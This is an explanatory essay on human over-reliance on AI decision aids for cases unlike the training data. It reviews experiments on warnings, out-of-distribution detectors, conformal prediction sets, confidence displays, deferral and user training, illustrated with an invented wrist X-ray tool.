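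With the biographies, by contrast, people agreed with the model slightly more often on the short ones, usually by less than two points, and the difference was significant in only one group. Liu and colleagues suggest that people were less confident in their own judgement when they had little text to go on, so they turned to the AI. With a longer biography they felt surer of themselves and overruled more of the AI's correct answers.

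People may have felt that way, but those who worked without the AI were more accurate on the short biographies than on the long ones. They also matched more of the AI's correct answers on the short ones, so its advice did not cause all of the rise in agreement. Relying on the model would still have been sensible, because even after its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points, it was 8 points more accurate than the average person.

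The researchers had hoped that people would improve on the AI's decisions most when cases were unfamiliar. On familiar cases, people with AI assistance did worse than the AI alone in every task. On unfamiliar cases the gap narrowed, but no group did significantly better than the AI. The gap also narrowed for people who worked without AI, mainly because the AI got worse, so the narrowing is weak evidence that people used the AI's advice more wisely.

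None of the three tasks resembles that of a physician who can read an image of a child's wrist well. In ICPSR, people outperformed the AI on unfamiliar cases by less than one point, and both were close to guessing. The experiment therefore can't show what people do when the AI fails on a case they could have judged correctly themselves.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether people would use the AI better if they could change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. A physician with such a tool could check whether the AI would still draw a box on the wrist if the patient were 40.

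The interactive version didn't make people more accurate or reduce their over-reliance compared with the fixed display. In the ICPSR task, the group that had the interactive version throughout agreed with more wrong predictions than any other group. Yet in both recidivism tasks, participants were more likely to call the AI's help useful when they had the interactive version.

The interactive version may have drawn participants' attention to the wrong features. When the researchers asked which features had mattered most, ICPSR participants who had used it named age and type of offence more often than the others did, and previous convictions less often, though convictions predicted the outcome better. COMPAS participants who had used it named race and sex more often. Age also separated the familiar defendants from the unfamiliar ones, but participants could have used it as a clue about the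 model only if they had known which defendants the model was trained on.

### A result in the opposite direction

Chiang and Yin's 2021 paper *You'd Better Stop!* is about reliance under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes. Lai and colleagues report that people relied on the model more on unfamiliar cases, even though it was less accurate there, and call this surprising. They don't report the size of the effect, so it could be slight, as in BIOS, or large.

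People's knowledge of the task could explain why the two studies differ. In a pilot for Liu and colleagues, one participant expected an AI to be better at judging a person from a short text than at predicting "something that hasn't happened". Others rejected predictions whose explanations clashed with their own views, for example when the model treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would comply. People with a firm view of a case have a reason, good or bad, to resist the AI. If the unfamiliar cases in Chiang and Yin's experiment left people with no view of their own, they had little reason to resist it, and following it may even have been the better choice.

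A lack of feedback could also keep people relying on AI in unfamiliar cases. Lu and Yin found that people who don't learn whether a model is right judge it by whether it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. If people feel unsure about the same cases that are unfamiliar to the model, they rarely see it make what looks like an obvious mistake, and the trust they formed on familiar cases carries over.

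Reliance also depends on whether people can tell that the cases have changed. To do so, they need to know both what the case is like and what the model learned from. A participant who sees that a defendant is 22 knows about the case but not about the training data, and the same is true of the physician in the example of the child's wrist.

To test these explanations against each other, researchers could tell half the participants which cases the model had learned from, and give half of each group the right answer after every case. They would also need everyone's unaided answers. If the information about training alone lowered r on unfamiliar cases, people had lacked only that knowledge. If r fell only with feedback, people would have to see the model fail before they changed their behavior, which could take years with a rare kind of patient.

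### Adjusting in the right direction, but too little

Both studies asked whether people rely on AI more or less, but people might rely on it less for unfamiliar cases and still rely on it too much. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues (2026) looked at how large the change is. Their participants made predictions with the help of an AI, whose figure they could adjust. The researchers expected *naïve adjusting behaviour*, in which people make adjustments that are too similar for familiar and unfamiliar cases, when unfamiliar ones call for larger adjustments.

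Suppose an AI predicts how many days patients need to recover from surgery. It predicts 2 days too few for kinds of patients it is familiar with and 12 too few for unfamiliar ones, so a person should add 2 or 12 days depending on the patient. The table gives invented results for people who see only one kind of patient and for people who see both.

| | Days added, familiar patients | Days added, unfamiliar patients | Average distance from the best prediction |
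|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible adjustment | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Separate groups, each seeing one kind | 3 | 10 | 1.5 |
| One group seeing both kinds | 5 | 7 | 4 |

People who see both kinds of patient are right to add more days for the unfamiliar ones, but they overcorrect by 3 days for the familiar patients and undercorrect by 5 for the unfamiliar ones. Checking only the direction of their adjustments would miss these errors. On average, their predictions are 167% further from the best prediction than those of the separate groups.

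In the first of three experiments, people who faced a mixture of cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than people who faced only one kind. This suggests that people could learn a suitable adjustment for either kind but struggled to switch between the two. The emergency physician also faces a mixture, and because at most one in twenty of her patients is a child, she gets little practice in switching.

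However, a percentage can make a small error sound large. If people who saw one kind of case were very close to the best prediction, being two and a half times as far from it might not matter much in practice.

The second experiment tested two simple messages, a warning when a case's values were outliers, meaning they were not representative of the training data, and an endorsement when they were representative. Warnings reduced the distance from the best prediction by an average of 35%, endorsements by 28%, and both together by 49%. In the recovery example, these reductions would cut the distance from 4 days to 2.6 with warnings, 2.9 with endorsements and 2.0 with both. Even with both messages, people who saw a mixture would do worse than the separate groups, who were off by 1.5 days.

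Adding endorsements to warnings removed about a fifth of the error that remained with warnings alone, even though a participant who gets warnings could treat a case without one as familiar. In the recovery example, half of the problem is that people add too many days for familiar patients, and an endorsement addresses that half directly.

The third experiment added "fringeliers", cases only marginally outside the range of the training data, and the messages still worked. This matters because a warning needs a cutoff, and an AI doesn't suddenly get worse at that point. If the wrist tool's training data began at age 18, a warning would appear for a 17-year-old boy as well as a nine-year-old girl, though his wrist looks much more like an adult's.

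These results are further evidence that people can act on a case's unfamiliarity once someone points it out. They also fit the recidivism results, in which reliance fell little, if at all. But participants in an online experiment had little else to focus on, and each could respond by adjusting a number. A physician deciding whether to put on a cast has only two options, so she can't settle partway between the AI's advice and her own opinion.

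If people adjust too little, a hospital might prefer to combine their judgement with the AI's by a formula. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested such formulas on forecasts and other predictions. For a human estimate φ_H and an AI estimate φ_AI, the combined estimate is

θ = β₀ + β₁φ_H + β₂φ_AI

where the three β values come from past cases. The researchers left out one topic at a time, fitted the formula to the others, and compared its error on the missing topic with that of a formula fitted to that topic. Some topics showed little or no loss. On one set of questions about prices, the formula from the other topics did better, perhaps because it had more data behind it.

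The loss was hard to predict, though, and in one dataset it sometimes appeared where the relation between human and AI estimates had changed greatly. With fixed weights, the formula gives the AI the same influence on familiar and unfamiliar cases, so it can produce the same mistake as the people it was meant to replace. A hospital could fit separate weights for children only if it had enough children's results.

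### Deciding in advance where to trust a model

Even with warnings, people must decide how far to trust the AI in each case. Lai and colleagues propose that people decide this before the AI is used, an approach they call *conditional delegation*. People study the model's behaviour, write rules for which cases it can be trusted with, and let it act only on those. All other cases go to manual review or to another system.

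They tested the idea on moderating online comments, where a wrong decision does little harm but there are far too many comments for people to read. A participant could search for a keyword, check how a model had labelled the comments containing it, and adopt the keyword as a rule if the labels looked sound. The system would then act only on comments that contained an adopted keyword and that the model had labelled toxic.

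The main measure was *precision*, the share of flagged comments that are toxic. If a model flags 100 comments and 60 are toxic, its precision is 60%. A set of keywords might keep 50 of those flags, 45 of them correct. Precision would rise to 90%, but the system would no longer catch the other 15 toxic comments.

The researchers recruited 240 online workers and gave them either a model trained on comments from the same community or one trained on different data. The workers' rules made both models more precise. But the combination of rules and model beat keyword rules that used no AI only when the model was trained on the same community's comments. With the other model, moderators would have done better to use keyword rules alone.

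The workers could tell to some extent where even an unfamiliar model was reliable, which is more encouraging than the results on individual cases. This was easier to judge because they could look at many of the model's labels together and read the comments to see whether the labels made sense. The limiting factor was the model, whose better areas weren't good enough to make up the difference.

Lai and colleagues also report running a version of their model, without such rules, on a real forum. The moderators asked them to turn it off because it flagged too many harmless comments. The moderators saw these false alarms in their daily work, and anyone could recognise one by reading the comment, whereas a physician who puts a cast on a healthy arm gets no comparable sign of the error.

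For the wrist tool, conditional delegation could be a simple rule that the tool draws boxes only for patients aged 18 or over. The hospital would have to set the rule before the first child arrived, and someone there would have to know or suspect that age mattered. The rule would not protect against a difference nobody had thought of, such as a new scanner that stores images slightly differently.

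### What a clinical test would need

All these experiments used online workers or other lay people, and the recidivism and biography models were simple linear classifiers. The clinical trials of wrong advice can't show whether clinicians rely less on a tool when the scanner, the hospital or the kind of patient is new to it. Most of these trials used planted errors, and Leroy and colleagues, who used real ones, didn't measure how unusual the children were.

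*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) addresses the question more directly, though its study of potential users took place online rather than in a clinic. After finding that several health models failed on data unlike their training data, the researchers showed participants predictions with a confidence score based on how much each case differed from that data. Participants trusted predictions with low scores less and were less willing to base a medical decision on them. Because the score flagged unfamiliar cases, the study can't show whether people would have noticed them on their own.

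A proper test would need roughly 50 of the tool's errors on each kind of case to estimate a reader's over-reliance to within about 14 percentage points either way. The wrist tool errs on 4% of adults and 40% of children, so the reader would have to see 1,250 adult X-rays and 125 children's. At one a minute, that would take about 23 hours, or twice as long if the reader also had to judge every X-ray without the tool. Researchers could divide the X-rays among ten physicians if they wanted only the group's average.

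They could also save time by leaving out most of the adult X-rays that the tool reads correctly. Physicians would then see it fail on adults far more often than it does in practice, and might start to distrust it on every patient. That would hide the pattern the test was meant to detect, in which physicians who have good reason to trust the tool on adults extend that trust to children.

The choice of readers matters as much as the choice of X-rays. An emergency physician who seldom treats children may follow the tool on a child's wrist because she doesn't know that such cases are unfamiliar to it, or because she doesn't know enough about children's wrists to judge its answer. To help separate these explanations, staff from a children's hospital could read the same X-rays with the same tool, also without being told how it was trained. If they relied on it less for children and she didn't,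 the difference would probably come from their knowledge of children's wrists, since they would know no more about the tool than she did.

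## Warnings and confidence displays

In experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, people adjusted an AI's predictions better when they were warned that a case was unlike the AI's training data. A hospital that wanted such warnings would need software to estimate how much each X-ray differs from the training data, including in ways nobody had anticipated.

### How a detector flags a case

Out-of-distribution detectors can score an input in many ways. The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the highest probability that the classifier gives to any answer. A low value counts as a sign that the case is unfamiliar, so the detector flags anything below its threshold.

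Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that this score can work even though the probability itself is misleading. When they fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. It was usually even more confident about real digits, so the score separated digits from noise with an AUC of 0.90. (Here the AUC is the chance that a random familiar case gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one.)

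The score did much worse when the unfamiliar cases resembled the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in newspaper text and tested it on tweets and blogs. The AUC was 0.80 for tweets but only 0.61 for blogs, which are closer to newspaper style. The network's average confidence on the blogs was 93%. A child's wrist resembles an adult's far more than noise resembles a digit, so the blog result is more relevant to the wrist tool.

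A second kind of score measures how far the input is from the training data. Before a network chooses an answer, it turns the image into a list of numbers called *features*. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average features μ_c of the training images for each answer c, and a matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. For a new image with features f(x), the distance to the nearest average is

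d(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

This is a squared *Mahalanobis distance*. The term Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences in features that vary a lot among the training images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that, with the training images summarised this way, the software doesn't have to store the features of every one.

If the features vary independently, the formula measures each difference in standard deviations, squares it and adds up the squares. Suppose the wrist tool uses two features. The first averages 6 for fractures and 2 for healthy wrists, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 3 for both, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

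| | First feature | Second feature | Distance from fractures | Distance from healthy wrists | Probability of a fracture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a fracture | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 10 | 98.2% |
| Child with a growth plate | 9 | 5 | 25 | 65 | over 99.9999% |

The gap between the two distances is 8 for the adult and 40 for the child, so the tool's confidence is higher for the child. But the child's X-ray is also far from both averages, as shown by d(x), which is 25 for the child and 2 for the adult.

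To set the threshold, the hospital can score a batch of adult X-rays and choose the distance that 95% of them fall below. The detector will then flag about 5% of adult X-rays. This step doesn't require any children's X-rays, but the hospital would have to test the detector on some to learn how many it catches.

Lee and colleagues ran such a test with a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, using pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar cases. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs, the maximum softmax probability caught 32% of the house numbers and the basic distance score caught 55%. The distance score caught 96% after the researchers slightly altered each image before scoring it and combined scores from several layers of the network. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports a further improvement from normalising the features first.

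A detector can recognize a picture of a house number as unfamiliar more easily than an image of a child's wrist. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tested 24 detection methods on 14 sets of medical images, including tissue slides, endoscopy pictures and brain scans. It concluded that developers who pick the methods that do best on everyday photographs will probably choose poorly for medical images. A hospital would have to test a detector on its own scans, including examples from the kinds of patients it is worried about.

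Researchers also disagree about what a detector should flag. Some argue that a model should cope with any change in how an image looks, and that detectors should flag only new kinds of content, such as an elbow sent to a wrist tool. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that some changes hide or distort details a clinician needs, and that no model should be expected to cope with those. The child's wrist supports this objection because the only possible answers are still "fracture" and "no fracture", so a detector for new content might fail to flag it even though the tool is much less accurate on it.

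### What 65 flags are worth

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 X-rays are of children, who are unfamiliar cases for the AI, and the rest are of adults, who are familiar ones. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 80% of the unfamiliar cases and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. It flags 0.80 × 20 = 16 children and misses 4, and it also flags 0.05 × 980 = 49 adults. Only 16 of the 65 flags, or about 25%, are right.

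A physician who hears that the detector catches 80% of unfamiliar cases may expect 80% of its flags to be correct, but with 49 adults for every child, most flags are false. Changing the threshold to reduce false flags also makes the detector miss more unfamiliar cases, as these invented settings show.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags | Share of flags that are right | Children not flagged |
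|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 80% | 215 | 9% | 1 |
| Middle | 80% | 95% | 65 | 25% | 4 |
| Strict | 50% | 99% | 20 | 50% | 10 |

The tool's answer can be right even when the flag is correct. If the tool misreads 40% of children and 4% of adults whether or not they are flagged, the middle setting flags about 6 misread children and 2 misread adults. The physician would find a mistake in roughly one flagged answer in eight. The flags are still useful, because a flagged answer is about three times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one (13% against 4%), but she would go through a long run of checks that found nothing.

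People often respond to a run of false alarms by ignoring the alarm, which Parasuraman and Riley called disuse, or by removing it, as the forum moderators studied by Lai and colleagues did. A false alarm can also mislead people who take it seriously. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study in which erroneous alerts in electronic prescribing software led to more prescribing errors overall.

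The absence of a flag can also do harm. With the middle setting, 935 X-rays have no flag and only 4 of them are of children, so an unflagged X-ray is very probably familiar. But it is much less certain that the tool has read it correctly, since about 39 of the tool's 47 errors are on unflagged X-rays, nearly all of them of adults.

Suppose the physician would catch 60% of the tool's errors without the detector, or about 28 of the 47. With the detector, she studies the flagged X-rays more closely and catches 80% of the errors there, or about 6 of 8. But if the lack of a flag makes her slightly less careful with the rest, and she catches only 50% of the errors there, her total falls to about 26. The detector would then have reduced the number of errors she catches overall, even though she catches more of those in children's X-rays.

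The gauge experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues and the breast-screening study by Taib and colleagues suggest that people relax in this way when a display gives no sign of trouble. Neither study used a detector for unfamiliar cases, so the size of the effect with such a detector is unknown.

### Showing more than one answer

A *conformal prediction set* replaces the tool's single answer with a list of every answer that remains plausible. When the list contains both "fracture" and "no fracture", the physician learns that the tool can't rule out either one. The set doesn't score how strange the input is.

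To build the sets, a developer takes n cases with known answers that the tool didn't train on. For each one, the developer calculates how badly the tool did, for example as

s = 1 − (probability the tool gave to the correct answer)

The developer then chooses an acceptable miss rate α, sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. For a new case, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

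With 999 adult X-rays and a miss rate of 2%, q is the 980th score. If q is 0.80, the set includes every answer the tool gives a probability of at least 20%. A wrist with probabilities of 90% and 10% gets one answer, and a wrist with 70% and 30% gets both.

Sets built this way are guaranteed to contain the correct answer at least 98% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the tool's probabilities are inaccurate or the tool is bad, since a bad tool just produces larger sets. But the new case and the earlier ones must be *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling them together would not change the probability of the observed data. This is true if they are all random draws from the same stream of patients. If the earlier patients were all adults, the guarantee doesn't cover a child. If the tool gives her growth plate a 99.9999% probability of being a fracture, the set will contain only "fracture",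 and it will look to the physician like the set for an easy adult case.

Adding children to the calibration cases restores the guarantee only on average. If 5% of patients are children, the sets can contain the right answer for 99.5% of adults but only 70% of children and still reach 98% overall. The developer could calibrate on children separately, but would need at least 49 children with known answers to guarantee a 2% miss rate. With fewer, the method has to give both answers for every child, which meets the guarantee but provides no useful information.

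### Confidence in numbers and words

A tool can also display a confidence level with its answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, lists numerical and verbal statements of certainty among the ways to reduce over-reliance. Language models can use phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", although they usually sound more assured. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded models' usual explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people overestimated the answers' accuracy less.

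There is less evidence from clinicians. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Wording that conveys a model's confidence more clearly would also convey any error in that confidence. If a model were wrongly 99% confident about an unfamiliar case, clearer wording would mislead the user more.

If people misjudge a confidence score, a designer might do better to show them a different one. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, using four tasks that ordinary people can attempt: dating a painting, recognising a city, spotting sarcasm and guessing someone's income level. Participants marked their answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale, and could then adjust their answer. The researchers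 told them that the advice was about 80% accurate. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, used in place of an AI's.

People changed their answer only about half the time, so the researchers trained a model to predict when they would and by how much. They used it to find a way of exaggerating the advice that should produce the most accurate final answers. If A is the log-odds of the original confidence (the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p)), the participant sees the confidence whose log-odds are

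A′ = αA + β

for A above zero, with the mirror image for the opposite answer. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%. The recommended answer never changes.

New participants, 50 for each task, then saw either the original or the exaggerated advice. The exaggerated advice improved accuracy more on nearly all the tasks. When the researchers repeated two tasks with British participants, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the exaggerated advice. The improvement was statistically significant when they combined the data from both countries.

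Exaggeration worked because these participants relied too little on good advice. People in the first round were right 64% to 73% of the time on their own, while the advice in the later experiment was right on 78% to 90% of questions. The gains were largest on the tasks where the advice was most accurate.

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, that the display can mislead the user, and say the method isn't suitable for practical use. They tested no experts, and participants didn't learn which answers were right, so they couldn't notice that answers marked "96%" were wrong more than 4% of the time. A clinician who noticed might discount every later score, including important ones.

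The formula also can't help anyone see that the tool is weak on unfamiliar cases, because it raises the displayed confidence without changing which cases look more certain than others. Suppose the physician, who is right on 80% of X-rays, accepts the wrist tool's answer in half of their disagreements, and exaggerated scores raise this to 70%. She would make about 30 more correct decisions among 950 adults, but 2 fewer among 50 children, for whom the tool is usually wrong when the two disagree. A trial of the display would show a clear improvement, and the harm to the children would be too small to notice in the total.

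### Signals about the case at hand

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance in a controlled study of 272 participants. People made better decisions when they were told how the system had performed on similar earlier cases, and this helped most when the AI was confident and wrong. Telling them its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. The participants didn't report understanding the system any better, so Wang suggests that people calibrate their trust more through exposure to a system than through explanations of it.

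The first result is what we would expect from the invented wrist figures. "Right on 12 of 20 similar X-rays" would be far more useful to the physician than an overall average. But with only 20 cases, the true rate could be anything from about 40% to 80%. The message also depends on having similar cases to count. If the software looks up the 20 nearest X-rays in a collection of adults, it will find 20 adults and may report that the tool was right on 19 of them. To be safe for a child, it would also have to check how near those cases are, as an out-of-distribution detector does.

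Physicians have also done better with a signal about each case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who ran the earlier trial of wrong advice from GPT-4o, posted a second trial in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

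Unlike in the first trial, both groups of physicians received the same flawed advice. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which the researchers call an anchor, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Reviewers who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The group that saw the accuracy figures and ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016).

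The ratings came from three language models. According to the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered before recruitment, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and each would give a confidence rating for the recommendation. The light would be red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that accuracy but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% would average 75% and turn the light red.

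The trial is good evidence that a warning can reduce the damage from wrong advice, because the two groups differed only in the signals. The benefit could be small, though, since the lower end of the confidence interval is 1.4 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the anchor from that of the traffic light, but Wang's results suggest that the traffic light produced most of the benefit. If the score averages all six cases, it combines any gain on the flawed advice with any loss from needless doubts about the sound advice.

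The signals' reliability on unfamiliar cases depends on the models that supply them. The researchers planted the errors, so a rating model that knew the correct diagnosis could spot them. If each of three models had an independent 80% chance of spotting an error, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). But language models learn from much of the same text, so on a disease that this text hardly covers, they could all lack the same knowledge and endorse the same wrong answer. GPT-5.1 was also rating advice from its own family, which makes shared mistakes more likely when errors aren't planted. The trial didn't test the signals on shared mistakes, where an orange or green light would probably make a physician more willing to accept the error.

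### Withholding the answer

Warnings leave the physician with an answer she may follow anyway. Deferral removes it. A component called a *router* decides whether each case goes to the AI or to a person, and developers can train it on past cases by minimising

(1/n) × Σ [ (1 − r(xᵢ)) L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) + r(xᵢ) (L(uᵢ, yᵢ) + c) ]

Here r(xᵢ) is 1 if the router sends case i to a person and 0 otherwise, uᵢ is the person's answer, and c is the cost of the person's time. As in ordinary training, h(xᵢ) is the AI's answer, yᵢ is the correct answer, and L is the penalty for an error. The best router sends a case to a person when the person's expected loss plus c is smaller than the AI's expected loss. If the penalty for an error is 1 and c is 0.05, a physician who misreads 20% of children's cases has a total of 0.25, against 0.40 for the wrist tool. The router should therefore send children's cases to her.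 It should leave adults' cases with the tool, whose expected loss on them is 0.04.

In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) train the router and the AI together, so that the AI can concentrate on cases people find hard and neglect those the router will send to people. Their method is for decisions, such as which interest rate to offer a borrower, where past records show only how the chosen action turned out. In tests with real and simulated human decisions, people and the AI together did better than either alone.

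But the router learns from the same records as the AI, so it has the same blind spot. If the records contain no children, it may send a child to the AI because her X-ray shares some feature with easy adult ones. More generally, Gao and colleagues note that the AI tends to do badly on unfamiliar cases and that the router can't easily detect this. They therefore add an out-of-distribution detector that learns a boundary around the training data and sends whatever falls outside it to a person.

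Deferral is therefore only as good as the detector. At the middle threshold, the detector would miss 4 of the 20 children, and no physician would see their X-rays if the AI decides its cases alone. The physician would also have to read the X-rays of the 49 adults flagged by mistake without the tool's help. A physician who is right 80% of the time would gain about 3 correct answers on the 16 deferred children and lose about 8 on the adults, compared with following the tool on every X-ray. For deferral to break even, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 20 of the 980 adults, a specificity of 98%. Showing the flag together with the answer avoids some of that loss, but it gives the physician a wrong box to follow when the patient is a child.

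Gao and colleagues send unfamiliar cases to people because human reasoning often adapts better to new situations, and they cite evidence that people price unusual orders better than algorithms do. For wrist X-rays, whether this helps depends on who receives the case. An emergency physician who reads only 60% of children's X-rays correctly would do no better than the tool she replaced, so the hospital would have to send those X-rays to someone who reads children's wrists regularly.

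## Training, explanations and the order of review

Out-of-distribution detectors and deferral both depend on software that can detect an unfamiliar case. A hospital could instead teach the physician where the tool fails, give her explanations that help her check its answers, or ask her to read each X-ray before she sees the box. Researchers have tested all three, but rarely on cases unlike the AI's training data.

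### Choosing examples that teach

If a trainer showed the physician X-rays chosen at random, nearly all of them would be of adults whose wrists the tool reads correctly. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, use an algorithm to choose more instructive examples. It relies on a simple model of how people learn when to use an AI. A person who meets a new case z recalls the lessons she learned on similar cases and acts on them. If no lesson was similar enough, she does what she would have done before the training:

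decision(z) = weighted vote of the lessons near z, if there are any; otherwise, her prior habit

The algorithm uses past cases with known answers, the AI's answers to them and an estimate of how often people get them right. It tries each case as a possible lesson, varying how far the lesson extends, and calculates how many errors the person would still make. It keeps the lesson that leaves the fewest errors, then searches for the next. For the wrist tool, it might choose a nine-year-old's X-ray, with the lesson "ignore the box" extending to other children but not to adults. The trainer also shows two contrasting cases, one just inside the limit and one at its edge.

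The researchers tested this on 150 online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty workers studied nine chosen examples and wrote down a rule after each one. They then answered 15 new questions and could hand any of them to the AI without seeing its answer. Another 50 had no training but could see the AI's answers.

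The two groups scored almost the same, 58.2 and 57.6 out of 100, on a measure of how closely their answers matched the correct ones. The trained workers had less information during the test, so the comparison may understate what they learned. But only 25 of the 50 wrote rules that correctly described the AI's weak topics, although the rules had no exceptions. Those 25 scored 62.8, against 53.5 for the rest. That gap may partly exist because people who can work out a rule are also better at answering questions.

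### Putting the rule into words

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, give people the rule instead of asking them to work it out. Their software turns each case into a list of numbers, e, so that similar cases have similar numbers. It then looks for regions where people use the AI badly. A case belongs to a region with centre c and radius γ if

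‖w ∘ (e − c)‖ < γ

where w gives some of the numbers more weight than others. Each region comes with a rule, either "use the AI's answer" or "ignore it". The software looks for the region and rule with the largest gain:

G = Σ (loss with the person's present habits − loss if she follows the rule)

The sum covers every case in the region. A language model, GPT-3.5, then describes the region in words. The software searches for cases outside the region that fit the description and cases inside the region that don't, and the language model uses them to improve the description. In one example, a first description of highways at night became more specific after the software found a busy city street that resembled it.

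Suppose the physician accepts the wrist tool's answer in half of their disagreements. With the figures used before, she would be right on 836 of 950 adults and 35 of 50 children. Always following the tool on adults would give 912 right answers, a gain of 76. Ignoring it on children would give 40, a gain of 5. The software would therefore first teach her to trust the tool on adults, and if it could teach only a few rules, it might never teach the one about children. In tests of the algorithm, the researchers also required each region to contain at least 1% of the cases, so children could not form their own region at a hospital where one patient in 200 is a child.

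The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred road photographs and answering multiple-choice questions. About 50 online participants took part in each condition of the first task. Some also saw the relevant rule on screen as a recommendation whenever a case fell into one of the regions.

| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
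| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons and with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance. They made no difference to accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The AI was so much better than the participants at these questions that they had little to gain from ignoring it, and Mozannar and colleagues suspect that its convincing explanations also weakened the lessons. Recommendations without lessons seemed to make people worse at these questions, although that drop could be chance given the number of comparisons.

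The lessons and the test cases came from the same collections of photographs and questions. The 2022 experiment had the same limitation, so neither study shows what trained people do on kinds of cases the lessons left out.

### When a person knows the weak spot but not the answer

A hospital that knows where its AI tends to fail can tell staff about it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested messages such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some had an AI, and some had both the AI and the messages.

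Each person judged 30 cases. The researchers had prepared the AI's answers in advance. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only 40% of one group of five other cases and 20% of a second group of five. The messages appeared on those ten cases.

For reviews and birds, people with the AI and the messages were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without messages. The satellite task showed no overall difference, probably because people were already right about 90% of the time without help.

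The messages worked best on two species of woodpecker. People could tell these apart on their own, but did worse when they saw the AI's answer, which was usually wrong. With a message, they were about as accurate as people without the AI. On fake reviews, the messages didn't help with the cases they described. Participants learned that the AI was probably wrong about a short review, but they may have had no better way to judge it themselves.

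A message that the wrist tool is right on only 60% of children would have the same limits. A physician who can read a child's wrist could rely on her own judgement, as people did with the woodpeckers, but one who can't would know only that she needed help. The message might still protect the child if it led her to call a colleague, which the participants in this experiment couldn't do.

### Showing people failures

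Trainers can also let people see the system fail. In the simulated spacecraft experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey described earlier, the aid gave some participants a few wrong diagnoses during training. These participants later checked more of the readings behind its advice than those who had only been told that it could fail, though their checking was still incomplete.

A more recent experiment had a less welcome result. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) asked 234 people to identify fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time and highlighted the words behind its answer. Participants judged two sets of ten reviews, and 177 of them did a "debugging" exercise between the sets. They looked for mistakes in the AI's answers and highlights on eight more reviews, four of which the AI had got wrong, and learned after each one what they had missed.

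The exercise didn't help people estimate the AI's accuracy. After it, when they initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%, and their own accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. They had already been underestimating the AI, guessing it was right on about six reviews in ten, and the exercise gave them another reason to ignore it. They also didn't get better at resisting its errors. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own 61% of the time, compared with 64% before.

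The exercise may not have caused the decline. The researchers found no significant difference in how reliance changed across the four groups, which included 57 people who had judged eight ordinary reviews instead of doing the exercise. Everyone may simply have become tired or less willing to switch during the sessions, which lasted 51 minutes on average.

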